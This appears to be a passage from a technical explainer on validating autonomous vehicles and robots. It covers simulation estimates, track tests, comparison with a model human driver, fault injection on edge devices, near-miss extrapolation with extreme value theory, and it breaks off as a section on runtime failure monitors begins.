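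Autoware crashes far more often than human drivers by either benchmark, so the choice of benchmark hardly matters for it. But a safer car, with 2.4 crashes per million miles, would crash 29% more often than human drivers by the earlier benchmark and 20% less often by the later one.

### What "unbiased" means

Liu and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, which means that its average over many repeated tests would equal the true crash rate in the simulated traffic. That rate may differ from the rate on real roads. If the simulation assumes that late approvals happen on 1 trip in 10,000 but they really happen on 1 in 1,000, the delivery robot's late-approval collisions are ten times as common as estimated. Simulating a million more trips would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

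Estimates of how often rare failures occur are especially sensitive to such assumptions. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) estimate how often a neural network fails to detect the runway as an aircraft comes in to land. They assume that the angle of descent varies around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, but note that historical flight data could improve this assumption. If the network failed only on descents steeper than 5 degrees, it would fail on about 0.003% of landings under their assumption. If the standard deviation were really 0.7 degrees, it would fail on about 0.2%, nearly 70 times as many. This matters in practice because Moss and colleagues say their method already supplements the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

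Human behaviour is harder to model than a physical quantity such as an angle. In one *TeraSim* crash, a car cut in front of Autoware, which braked to a stop and then moved off so slowly that the car behind ran into it. The frequency of such crashes depends on how people react to a hesitant robotaxi. Simulated drivers whose errors match those in ordinary human crashes may not react to one as real people do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to simulate human behaviour realistically over long periods, and to simulate what the sensors detect.

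A developer can correct some wrong assumptions without repeating the simulation. If the robot's operator counts late approvals and finds them on 1 trip in 1,000, the weight of each simulated collision rises from 0.0002 to 0.002, and the estimate rises from 5 to 50 collisions per million trips. This count would reveal the error long before there were enough collisions to do so. But if the simulator has no wet roads, changing the weights cannot add the collisions that happen on them.

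## Physical tests on the track and on the device

A physical test includes things that a simulator may leave out, such as wet roads, the camera lens, the brakes and the chip that runs the software. But each track run takes minutes and needs a crew, so testers cannot search thousands of conditions and have to choose a few to repeat.

### Set scenarios

Liu and colleagues proposed a basic driving test, the Behavioral Competency Test, that checks 14 skills, such as merging into a roundabout. Testers don't need access to the car's software, so an outside body could run the test without the developer's help.

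For each skill, the testers vary a few starting conditions and grade each case by how hard the car has to brake. Suppose a vehicle cuts in at a distance *g* ahead, travelling slower than the car by a speed *v*. To avoid hitting it, the car needs a steady deceleration of at least:

deceleration = *v*<sup>2</sup> / (2*g*)

If the vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead and is 5 metres a second slower, the car must brake at 1.25 metres per second squared, which is gentle. If the vehicle is 10 metres a second slower, the car must brake at 5, which is hard. If the vehicle is 15 metres a second slower, the car must brake at 11.25, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

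Liu and colleagues compared these values with how human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A case is high-risk if fewer than 1% of the drivers braked as hard as it requires. The test leaves out cases that require harder braking than any recorded driver managed. This removes the unavoidable crashes that clutter the results of a failure search, but it may also remove a few cases that a computer could have handled.

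The car attempts each case three times. It fails the case if it collides in any run, and it fails the skill if it fails any case. Liu and colleagues report that Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills in simulation.

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle enters the car's lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Oncoming vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 55.6% |
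| Vehicle merges into the roundabout ahead of the car | 74 | 45.9% |
| Car turns right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 72 | 2.8% |
| Car turns left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| The six other skills | 286 | 0% |

The paper reports these percentages as shares of cases, but they must be shares of runs. For the oncoming vehicle, 71.2% of 51 cases is not a whole number, while 109 of 153 runs rounds to 71.2%.

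In simulation, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs away from a marked crosswalk and in none of 150 runs at one. The simulation gave it the pedestrian's exact position in every run, so the collisions must come from how the software predicts, plans or steers, and cannot be due to detection errors.

A car can pass the test and still drive in risky ways. Autoware passed the cut-in skill but overreacted in 81% of the runs, and a car that brakes too hard risks being hit from behind. In six of the crosswalk runs, it entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it. By the 3/*n* rule, 150 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above 2% in cases like these, so the test is far too short to show that failures are rare, though it can show that a car lacks a basic skill.

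Liu and colleagues then tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software on the university's track. They tested two skills that Autoware had failed, which were responding to a vehicle turning left across the car's path and to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The tests used a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The Tesla used its own sensors, drove at about 20 mph and passed all ten cases, five for each skill.

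If these cases were about as hard as the simulated ones, software with collision rates as high as Autoware's would almost certainly have failed at least one. But a car that fails one such case in four on average would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. The trial also did not cover the other 12 skills, higher speeds or later versions of the software. Liu and colleagues present the trial only as a demonstration that the test works on a real car.

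### Comparison with a model human driver

A collision does not always mean that a car drove badly, since a good human driver might have crashed too. Waymo therefore compares its system with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a computer model of a driver who, according to The Robot Report, is always paying attention and responds as quickly as possible. The model's response time starts when something surprising happens, such as a car failing to slow for a red light.

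How long the response takes depends on how suddenly the danger develops. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a straight-line fit to human data:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the danger takes to become clear. If *a* is 0.4 seconds and *b* is 0.5, the model driver responds after 0.5 seconds to a child who runs out from behind a van, where the ramp-up time is 0.2 seconds. It responds after 1.4 seconds to a car ahead that slows gradually over two seconds. Waymo can make the comparison stricter by lowering *a*. At 30 mph, lowering it by 0.1 seconds gives the model driver another 1.3 metres to brake.

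Waymo (2022) reports that its system collectively did as well as NIEON or better, both for all collisions and for those that could cause serious injury. NIEON is a demanding benchmark because no real driver is always attentive. However, the result is collective, so the system may have done worse in some types of conflict. Waymo also ran the comparison itself and chose how strict to make it.

The test covers only conflicts that another road user starts. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which applies the model to reconstructed fatal crashes, distinguishes avoiding a collision from avoiding the conflict that precedes it. The model driver takes over only once the conflict has begun, so if a robotaxi follows too closely, the model driver starts with the same short gap. Both may then crash, and the comparison will not count the close following against the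 robotaxi.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor called ReD ("reference driver"), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD uses active inference, a theory that people continually predict what will happen and act to get the outcome they want and reduce their uncertainty. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) comes with public code, so outsiders can check whether the model brakes and steers like a person, but they cannot run Waymo's software to compare it with the model.

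### Do simulated failures happen on the track?

A model driver exists only as software, so any comparison with it takes place in simulation. The comparison's value depends on whether the tested car would behave the same way on a real road. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this for one situation, in which a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

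Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in about 2% of the simulated runs. They then repeated seven of the versions on a test track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform, for 23 runs in all.

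| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including 1 collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs that the simulation predicted would be unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe, compared with 6.7% of those it predicted would be safe. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the simulation was useful for predicting which runs would be unsafe. However, only eight runs were predicted to be unsafe, so the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

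The 6.7% matters more than it seems because nearly all versions were safe in simulation. If these percentages held for all 1,294 versions, the simulation would have caught about 16 real dangers and missed about 85. The 85 is probably too high, since two-thirds of the "safe" track runs used versions chosen for being close to failure, but five runs of clearly safe versions are too few to give a better figure. Testers who run only simulated failures on the track can't learn how many failures the simulation misses.

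In the one test that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track, the simulated car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres in one of three runs. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings and attributed this to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding and going first. They found the same fault in three other unsafe runs. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

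About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day to complete around 25 runs. At that pace, Michigan's 783 cases, run three times each, would take about 94 days.

#### Where the disagreement comes from

A newer study, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), separates the possible causes. It tested two driving systems on a small model car that drove around obstacles on indoor tracks: a neural network that steers directly from camera images, and a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path.

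Both systems were tested in pure simulation, in reality, and in two setups that combined them. In the combined setups, the real car moved but received either fully simulated sensor data or real data with virtual objects added, which is known as mixed reality. Neither system failed in the easier layout. The table shows the failures in the tests where the results differed.

| Test | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
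|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, harder layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

The simulation raised a false alarm in the first row and missed real failures in the other two. A developer relying on the simulation would have tried to fix the camera system in the only one of the three cases where it worked.

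The failures came mainly from what the car sensed. Given the obstacles' exact positions, the modular system completed all eight runs in the harder layout on the real car, as it did in simulation. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far for the same throttle and turned left too sharply, but these errors did not cause the failures. The finding is directly relevant to Michigan's tests of Autoware, which also supplied exact positions.

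Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real tests each time, although the car did not always leave the lane at quite the same place. Mixed reality may let track testers add dangerous traffic without endangering anyone, but these were only a few indoor runs with a model car moving at about walking pace. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, that results from scaled cars do not automatically apply to full-size vehicles. They add that making a simulator look more real does not prove that its results agree with physical tests.

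Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, judge a simulator by what it is used to test. One that is good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. The rule is sensible, but Apollo's near miss on the track was a planning failure that the simulation had not shown.

### Faults that arise on the device

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco ran both driving systems on a desktop workstation instead of the small car's own computer, even in the real-world runs, to keep delays short and equal. An edge device has a smaller chip, which may run hot, and sensors that get dirty.

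Testers provoke such problems through fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and watching what the machine does. They often use a hardware-in-the-loop rig, in which the real on-board computer runs its software while a simulator supplies the sensor data and responds to the computer's commands.

Public measurements of how these faults affect safety are scarce, especially for compression, heat and delay. Ando notes in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* that robot benchmarks rarely focus on lost connections or the effort of calibration. Simple calculations at least show how large the effects could be.

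#### Compression

A developer usually trains a model on large computers and then shrinks it to fit the device. Quantization stores each of the model's numbers with fewer bits. With 8 bits, a number between −1 and 1 can take only 256 values, about 0.008 apart. With 4 bits, it can take only 16 values, about 0.13 apart. Pruning deletes connections that seem to matter little. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one.

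All three can leave average accuracy nearly unchanged while making the model worse on rare cases. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when its score exceeds 0.50, and rounding shifts each score by up to 0.02. It will still detect a pedestrian in daylight who scores 0.95, but it may miss one in a dark coat at night who scores 0.51. If the compressed model misses ten more pedestrians in 10,000 test images, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. But if all ten are among the 50 pedestrians in dark coats, it misses an extra fifth of that group.

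To catch this, testers can run the same recordings through both versions and examine every disagreement. They can also run a failure search for situations where only the compressed version fails. The companies in *In the Driver's Seat* rerun their simulations after compressing a model. This is necessary, but a simulation on a fast workstation can't show whether the compressed model runs fast enough on its own chip.

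#### Heat

A hot chip, like the delivery robot's, lowers its clock speed. Suppose a camera delivers an image every 50 milliseconds and the model normally takes 40 milliseconds to process it. If the chip halves its speed, the model takes 80. If the software processes every image in order, each one waits 30 milliseconds longer than the one before, so the 20th waits 570 milliseconds before processing starts. Software that skips to the newest image avoids the queue but processes fewer images.

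Testers can provoke this slowdown by putting the device in a heated chamber at the highest temperature in its operating domain and replaying recorded camera data until the chip stops getting hotter. A two-minute test at room temperature may end before the chip slows down. Sun on the casing and dust in the fan also make the chip hotter, so a cool, clean prototype can pass a test that the same robot would fail after a summer of deliveries.

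#### Delay

Besides heat, delays can come from other programs competing for the processor or from sensor data arriving late. At 13.4 metres a second, or 30 mph, a car travels 2.7 metres further before braking if its decision comes 200 milliseconds late. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian, it hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

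Average delays can hide this problem. If a computer normally takes 60 milliseconds but takes one second for one decision in 1,000, its average rises by less than 1 millisecond. At 20 decisions a second, the long delay happens about every 50 seconds, and the car travels 13.4 metres during each one without a new decision.

Testers can take a scenario that the car passes and add more and more delay until the car fails, which shows how much delay it can tolerate. Ando suggests counting missed deadlines and deliberately dropping data packets. He also proposes giving each planned action an expiry time, such as 500 milliseconds, like the one suggested for the delivery robot's approvals.

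#### Dirty and ageing sensors

Fog lowers the contrast of an image, mud hides part of it, and dead pixels accumulate with age. Vibration can also turn a camera slightly in its mount. A one-degree turn shifts the estimated position of an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres, enough to place a cyclist in the wrong part of the lane.

Testers can spray the lens or alter the images before they reach the model. Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026) altered the images in *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*. They recorded 796 pictures with a small wheeled robot, had a language model describe thousands of faults, and used an image generator to add the faults to the pictures. They then used 460 fault scenarios to test a neural network that finds the centre of the lane.

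The typical error rose by up to 99%, from about 0.105 to 0.209 on the study's scale. In the worst fog scenario, only 31% of predictions were within 0.10 of the right place. The paper concludes that normal test data are inadequate for edge AI.

The details make the 99% less convincing. Every fog, rain and low-light scenario in the paper raised the error by about 70% or more, and the largest increase came from fog labelled "slight". This pattern would make sense if the image generator had moved or blurred the lane markings regardless of which fault it was adding. Pasandideh and Rettberg automatically checked that each picture matched its description, but this does not show that the lane stayed in place. Running the clean pictures through the generator without adding a fault would show how much of the error the generator causes by itself.

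By comparison, the study cites LanEvil, a set of simulated scenes with shadows, reflections and road cracks, which reduced lane detectors' accuracy by 5.37% on average. The two figures use different measures, but the gap is a reason to check generated faults against real fog. The study scored images individually, so it does not show whether the robot would have left the lane.

#### Memory and computing errors

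A stray particle or an unstable voltage can flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit flips. In a number stored as 0.5 in the standard 32-bit format, flipping the last bit gives 0.50000006, which makes no difference. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which can dominate everything the network computes afterwards. Quantizing values to 8-bit whole numbers that represent the range −1 to 1 can limit this damage, because a single flip then changes a value by at most about 1.

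Many computers have memory with error-correcting codes, which are extra bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit. These codes do not catch errors in the computation itself, so *ReaLM* (2025) concentrates on those errors and imitates them with random bit flips. The tool in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) lets testers choose where and when to inject a fault into a running model. Both papers study language models in general. Vision-language-action models contain a language model, so the same tools may work on robots, but testers would have to measure the effect on the robot's movements rather than on text.

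Random bit flips can miss rare failures. A model with seven billion parameters of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits. If testers flip 3,000 of them at random, one per run, and nothing dangerous happens, then by the 3/*n* rule up to one bit in 1,000 could still be dangerous, or 112 million in total. Testing the exponent bits first is a better use of the time.

#### Several faults at once

Faults on a device can be harmless alone but cause a crash together, as with the delivery robot's late approval and slow motors. Suppose the car normally takes 0.3 seconds to react, so it needs about 17 metres to stop from 30 mph. If fog hides a pedestrian until the car is 18 metres away, the car can still stop in time. In clear weather, it can also stop in time with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, which increases its stopping distance to 19.5 metres. With both the fog and the delay, it hits the pedestrian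 at about 17 km/h.

*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a way to test such combinations. A language model turns written safety requirements into test cases, and a hardware-in-the-loop rig injects one sensor fault or several at once while the system runs. Adding heat and delay to the same rig would let testers find this collision without a track, a fog machine or a dummy.

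## Near misses as predictors of serious accidents

When fog is the only adverse condition, the test car stops about a metre short of the pedestrian and passes the test. On a public road, the same stop would count as a near miss, and a fleet has far more near misses than collisions. If near misses reliably rose and fell with serious accidents, a developer could use them to spot a dangerous update long before the danger was apparent from accident records.

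### Measuring how close it was

Time-to-collision is the time two road users would take to collide if both kept their present speed and path. Engineers have used it since the early 1970s. For one car following another, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, give a formula that amounts to:

time-to-collision = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead)

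The gap is the distance from the front of the following vehicle to the back of the one ahead. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 7.5 metres behind a van travelling at 10, has a time-to-collision of 7.5/5 = 1.5 seconds. If the following vehicle is no faster than the one ahead, the time-to-collision is infinite. The value changes from moment to moment, so analysts usually keep the lowest one from each encounter.

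Post-encroachment time suits paths that cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it:

post-encroachment time = arrival of the second − departure of the first

In the simulated crossing with slow motors, the delivery robot was off the road after 6.25 seconds and the car reached the robot's path after 7.2 seconds, so the post-encroachment time was 0.95 seconds. This measure requires no assumptions about what the robot or the car would have done next. But Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that it can be calculated only after the event is over, so a car cannot use it to decide when to brake.

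The simple time-to-collision formula covers only movement along the lane. Behera and colleagues developed a two-dimensional version for lorries with trailers and tested it on 30 simulated cut-ins. Their version identified 14 of the 15 sideswipe collisions, while an existing two-dimensional formula identified 7.

Neither measure shows how bad the crash would have been. A car approaching another at 2 metres a second from 2 metres away has a time-to-collision of 1 second and can stop with gentle braking. A car closing at 20 metres a second from 30 metres away has 1.5 seconds, which looks safer, but it must brake at 6.7 metres per second squared, close to the limit of its tyres. Antonsson (2024) makes this objection in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic* on behalf of a company that sells a rival measure, but these calculations support the objection.

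Other machines need different measures. A drone hovering 2 metres from a bridge isn't closing on it, so its time-to-collision is infinite until a gust pushes it towards the bridge. A robot arm reaches a time-to-collision of zero whenever it picks something up.

### Why near misses are attractive

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared police-reported crashes with hard braking by drivers using Google's Android Auto. Local roads in California had about 7.5 crashes and roughly 30,000 hard-braking events per million miles, a ratio of about 4,000 to 1. On motorways the ratio was about 600 to 1.

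Suppose a robotaxi has 2,000 near misses per million miles, where a near miss is a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds. It would have 100 near misses in 50,000 miles, whereas 100 crashes at the human rate would take 33 million miles. If a company first releases an update to 30 cars that together drive 40,000 miles a week, it should expect about 80 near misses in the first week if the update leaves the rate unchanged. An update that doubled the rate would produce about 160, far more than chance would explain.

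Disengagements and requests for remote help are also frequent, but they don't measure how close a collision came.

The company still has to estimate how many crashes to expect from 160 near misses. It could multiply by a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses, but *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) warns that this ratio is hard to keep stable and that it gives little insight into how accidents physically happen. The paper credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with introducing an alternative in 2006 that uses both the number of near misses and how close they were.

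### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

The alternative is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. The analyst fits a curve to the most extreme events on record and extends it to events more extreme than any of them. For traffic, the curve describes how quickly near misses become rarer as the time-to-collision approaches zero, the point at which a crash occurs.

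Let *y* be the number of seconds by which a near miss falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a near miss at 1.1 seconds has *y* = 0.4, and a crash has *y* = 1.5. If the threshold is strict enough, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution for a wide range of underlying data:

*G*(*y*) = 1 − (1 + ξ*y*/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

*G*(*y*) is the share of near misses with an excess of *y* or less. The scale σ sets how spread out the excesses are, and the shape ξ sets how the tail thins out and whether it ends. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes 1 − e<sup>−*y*/σ</sup>, and the tail thins out but never ends. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at *y* = σ/|ξ|, and larger excesses have zero probability under the formula.

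The expected number of crashes is the number of near misses times the share that go all the way to zero:

crashes = near misses × (1 + 1.5ξ/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

For 2,000 near misses per million miles and a scale of 0.3, the result depends heavily on the shape.

| Shape ξ | Share reaching zero | Crashes per million miles | Near misses below 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5<sup>−10</sup> = 1.7% | 35 | 113 |
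| 0 | e<sup>−5</sup> = 0.67% | 13.5 | 71 |
| −0.1 | 0.5<sup>10</sup> = 0.098% | 2 | 35 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Michigan's human drivers had 3 crashes per million miles. This robotaxi would crash more than four times as often as they did with a shape of 0, but less often with a shape of −0.1. The zero in the last row means only that the fitted curve stops exactly at the point of collision, and it doesn't prove that the car cannot crash.

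The scale matters too. With a shape of 0, lowering it by 10% cuts the forecast from 13.5 crashes to 7.7.

With all 2,000 near misses, an analyst can estimate the shape fairly well. If the true shape is −0.1, the usual formula for fitting errors gives a 95% range of about 0.8 to 4.6 crashes. With only 100 near misses, the forecast could be wrong by a factor of nearly 50 in either direction. Both ranges assume the curve holds down to zero, where there are no near misses to check it against.

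Choosing the threshold also takes judgment, because a loose one lets ordinary traffic affect the curve and a strict one leaves too few events. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) plotted the average amount by which events exceeded each threshold and looked for the point where the plot becomes a straight line, as expected in theory.

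### Checking forecasts against recorded crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula tested the method at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, where police had recorded between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year. The near misses came from simulations using two driver models, one based on fixed rules and the other on machine learning from more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction with each model.

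The rule-based drivers gave no usable forecast. Forecasts from the learned drivers fell within the 95% range of the recorded crash rate at all five junctions, with an average error of 0.61 crashes a year.

That is weak evidence for the method, because the police records covered only three years and the ranges are therefore wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have been within all five ranges, and a guess of one crash a year everywhere would have had a smaller average error, 0.53. Both guesses benefit from hindsight, though, and the method did correctly pick out the junction with the most crashes. The forecasts were also sensitive to how the curves were fitted. At one junction, fitting a curve to each simulated hour and averaging the results gave 1.79 crashes a year, while fitting a single curve to the same five hours gave 0.01.

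The calculation looks wrong. The published formula multiplies the chance that a near miss becomes a crash by the number of observation periods in a year, but leaves out how many near misses each period contains. At the worst junction, the published scale of 0.21 and shape of −0.15 put that chance at about 0.35%. At that rate, even ten near misses in the five hours would imply about 60 crashes a year, while the paper forecasts 2.11. This omission lowers the forecast, but the formula also treats every hour of the year as a weekday rush hour, which raises it. The agreement with police records may therefore be partly luck.

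Li and colleagues had far more data, with about 1.7 million crashes over ten years on 166,000 stretches of road. They used regression instead of extreme value theory and controlled for differences such as road type, number of lanes and whether there was a slip road. Places with more hard braking had more crashes, but the strength of the relation varied greatly. If they used natural logarithms, a doubled hard-braking rate was associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California.

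Their study compared roads using braking data from recent months and crashes from the previous decade, so it could detect only risks that persist for years, such as a badly designed junction. It doesn't show whether an increase in near misses after a software update means more crashes within days, which is what a robotaxi company wants to know.

#### Near misses seen by self-driving cars

Self-driving cars suit this work because they record the position and speed of everything around them ten times a second. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used Waymo recordings from six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They kept the lowest time-to-collision for each pair of vehicles, which gave 45 to 108 near misses per site. They then fitted a related extreme value curve designed for minimum values.

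Waymo had removed the places and dates from the recordings, so Anis and colleagues could not look up any crashes. They compared the model's forecasts with observed near misses instead. Added up over the six sites, the results were:

| Time-to-collision below | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | 83 | 76 |
| 0.7 seconds | 49 | 38 |
| 0.5 seconds | 22 | 15 |
| 0.3 seconds | 9 | 6 |
| 0.2 seconds | 5 | 2 |

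The forecast is 10% too high at 0.9 seconds and more than twice as high as it should be at 0.2 seconds. The last rows contain very few events, but the error seems to grow as the times get shorter, and forecasting crashes means extrapolating further still. The shape parameter was also unstable: for the Phoenix sites, it was −0.55 in the simplest model and close to zero once the model included the vehicles' speeds and accelerations. Other parameters changed too, so the crash forecast may not have changed as much as in the robotaxi example, but the two models imply different answers about whether the tail has an endpoint.

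*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) used recordings from another set of self-driving cars at 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. It included near misses with kerbs and central reservations as well as with other vehicles. The locations in the road's crash records were too imprecise to match, so this test also relied on near misses not used to fit the model. For near misses between vehicles, the model ranked a severe one above a milder one 89% of the time between junctions and 82% at junctions. For kerbs the figures were 79% and 75%. Like the earlier model, it forecast too many of the most severe events.

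Both studies therefore show that near misses can predict other near misses. Neither compares a forecast with a single recorded crash.

Measurement errors add to the difficulty. Salah and colleagues warn that a tracking system can do well on standard tests and still produce paths too unstable for near-miss analysis, for example by confusing two vehicles. A false jump in speed can look like a very short time-to-collision, and extreme value theory gives the shortest times the most influence over the tail. Anis, Zhou and Lord replayed critical cases and checked by eye that the movements were plausible, which is tedious but hard to avoid.

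### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small accidents predict large ones is much older than self-driving cars. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the less serious accidents at the base would reduce the major injuries at the top in proportion.

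Critics object that Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the ratio. More importantly, they argue that even a correct ratio would not show a common cause. Their usual example is the Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005 although the site's injury rate had looked good. That rate mostly counted things like slips and cuts, and preventing those would not have prevented the explosion, which followed the overfilling of a distillation tower.

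A fleet manager can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the delivery robots have 1,000 near misses a year with kerbs and 10 in which a late approval sends a robot out in front of a car. An update halves the kerb near misses and doubles the late approvals. Total near misses fall from 1,010 to 520, so the manager reports that safety has nearly doubled, even though a serious collision is now twice as likely.

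Defenders of near misses reply that the triangle fails when it mixes causes, and that near misses do predict severe events that happen in the same way. Li and colleagues cite two conditions that Guo and others proposed for using near-crashes. Crashes and near-crashes should have similar causal mechanisms, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. A car that brakes late for a pedestrian and stops just in time meets the first condition, since it would have hit the pedestrian if its tires had had a little less grip.

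The evidence for the reply is mostly indirect. On a Californian motorway where traffic joins and leaves within about 100 metres, Li and colleagues found more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average rate of hard braking. The crossing streams of fast traffic plausibly cause both. The Leeds study allows mechanisms to be compared. Both sets of simulated drivers produced realistic traffic volumes, but only the learned drivers had near misses resembling those of real people, and only their near misses gave usable forecasts. The flaw in the calculation weakens this evidence, as does the use of default settings for the rule-based drivers, since earlier studies got useful forecasts from such drivers after adjusting them to the site.

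At the worst junction, the learned drivers crashed 27 times in five simulated hours, equivalent to about 47,000 crashes a year, while at three other junctions they never crashed. Their training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so they had learned how people get into trouble and recover, but not how people fail to recover.

The results from Miami support separating near misses by type, because a single curve fitted to near misses between vehicles and near misses with kerbs would not describe either properly. At junctions, the closing speed and distance between vehicles helped to explain how severe their near misses were, but none of the movement variables had a clear effect on near misses with kerbs.

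Antonsson rejects hard braking altogether as a predictor of accidents, because a skilled driver may brake hard to avoid hitting a child, while a careless one can crash without braking hard. Both happen, but Li and colleagues' correlation shows that hard braking still carries some information about a road, though very little in California.

### Do the relations hold for machines?

The crash records in Leeds, California and Virginia come almost entirely from human drivers. Even in the recordings from self-driving cars, many of the near misses were between two human-driven vehicles nearby. Whether the same relations hold for robotaxis depends on whether they get into dangerous situations in the same way as human drivers do, and there are reasons to doubt that.

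A human driver who notices a pedestrian late usually still brakes or swerves, so most of these encounters are near misses. A machine that never detects the pedestrian does neither. Suppose the pedestrian takes 1.5 seconds to cross the car's path and doesn't jump clear, and the car arrives at a random moment. The car hits the pedestrian if it arrives during those 1.5 seconds. If it arrives in the second before or after, the result is a near miss, with a post-encroachment time below one second. On average, there are therefore four near misses for every three collisions. A company that expected hundreds of near misses per collision, as with human drivers, would wrongly take four near misses as a sign that collisions were unlikely.

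It might miss even those four, because the car's own log cannot record a near miss with a pedestrian the car never detected. Someone would have to find the event by reprocessing the recordings with a better detector or by using roadside sensors. A robotaxi that drives into an empty closed lane may also record no short time-to-collision, because the lane has nothing to hit.

The error can also go the other way. Software that overreacts when another car cuts in, as Autoware did in simulation, would brake hard far more often than a person without being more likely to hit the car in front. The extra braking raises the risk of being hit from behind. A relation between hard braking and crashes estimated from human drivers would probably get both the number and the type of crashes wrong.

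Robotaxi companies can check this because they know exactly when and where their own near misses and crashes happened. A fleet driving four million miles a week at the Michigan crash rate would have about 12 crashes a week, or around 300 in six months. The company could fit the curves to six months of near misses, separately for each type of conflict, and compare the forecasts with the crashes in the next six months. It would have to repeat the check after any update that changes how the car detects or avoids things, since the update may change the relation between near misses and crashes. There would still be too few deaths to test forecasts of fatal crashes, but the company would have no reason to trust those forecasts if the method could not forecast the fleet's minor crashes.

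## Monitors that run on the machine

An on-board monitor is software that checks the AI while it works. It can raise an alarm during the trip, when the machine may still have time to slow down, stop or ask for help, whereas a company can learn from its fleet's near misses only after they happen. To be useful, the monitor has to catch most failures, raise few false alarms and leave the machine enough time to respond.

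### Signals of trouble

A monitor computes a score that should rise as failure becomes more likely. One common score measures how unfamiliar the input is. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, calculate it with two neural networks. The first, *g*, has random weights that never change. They train the second, *f*, to reproduce the outputs of *g* on observations *o* from successful runs:

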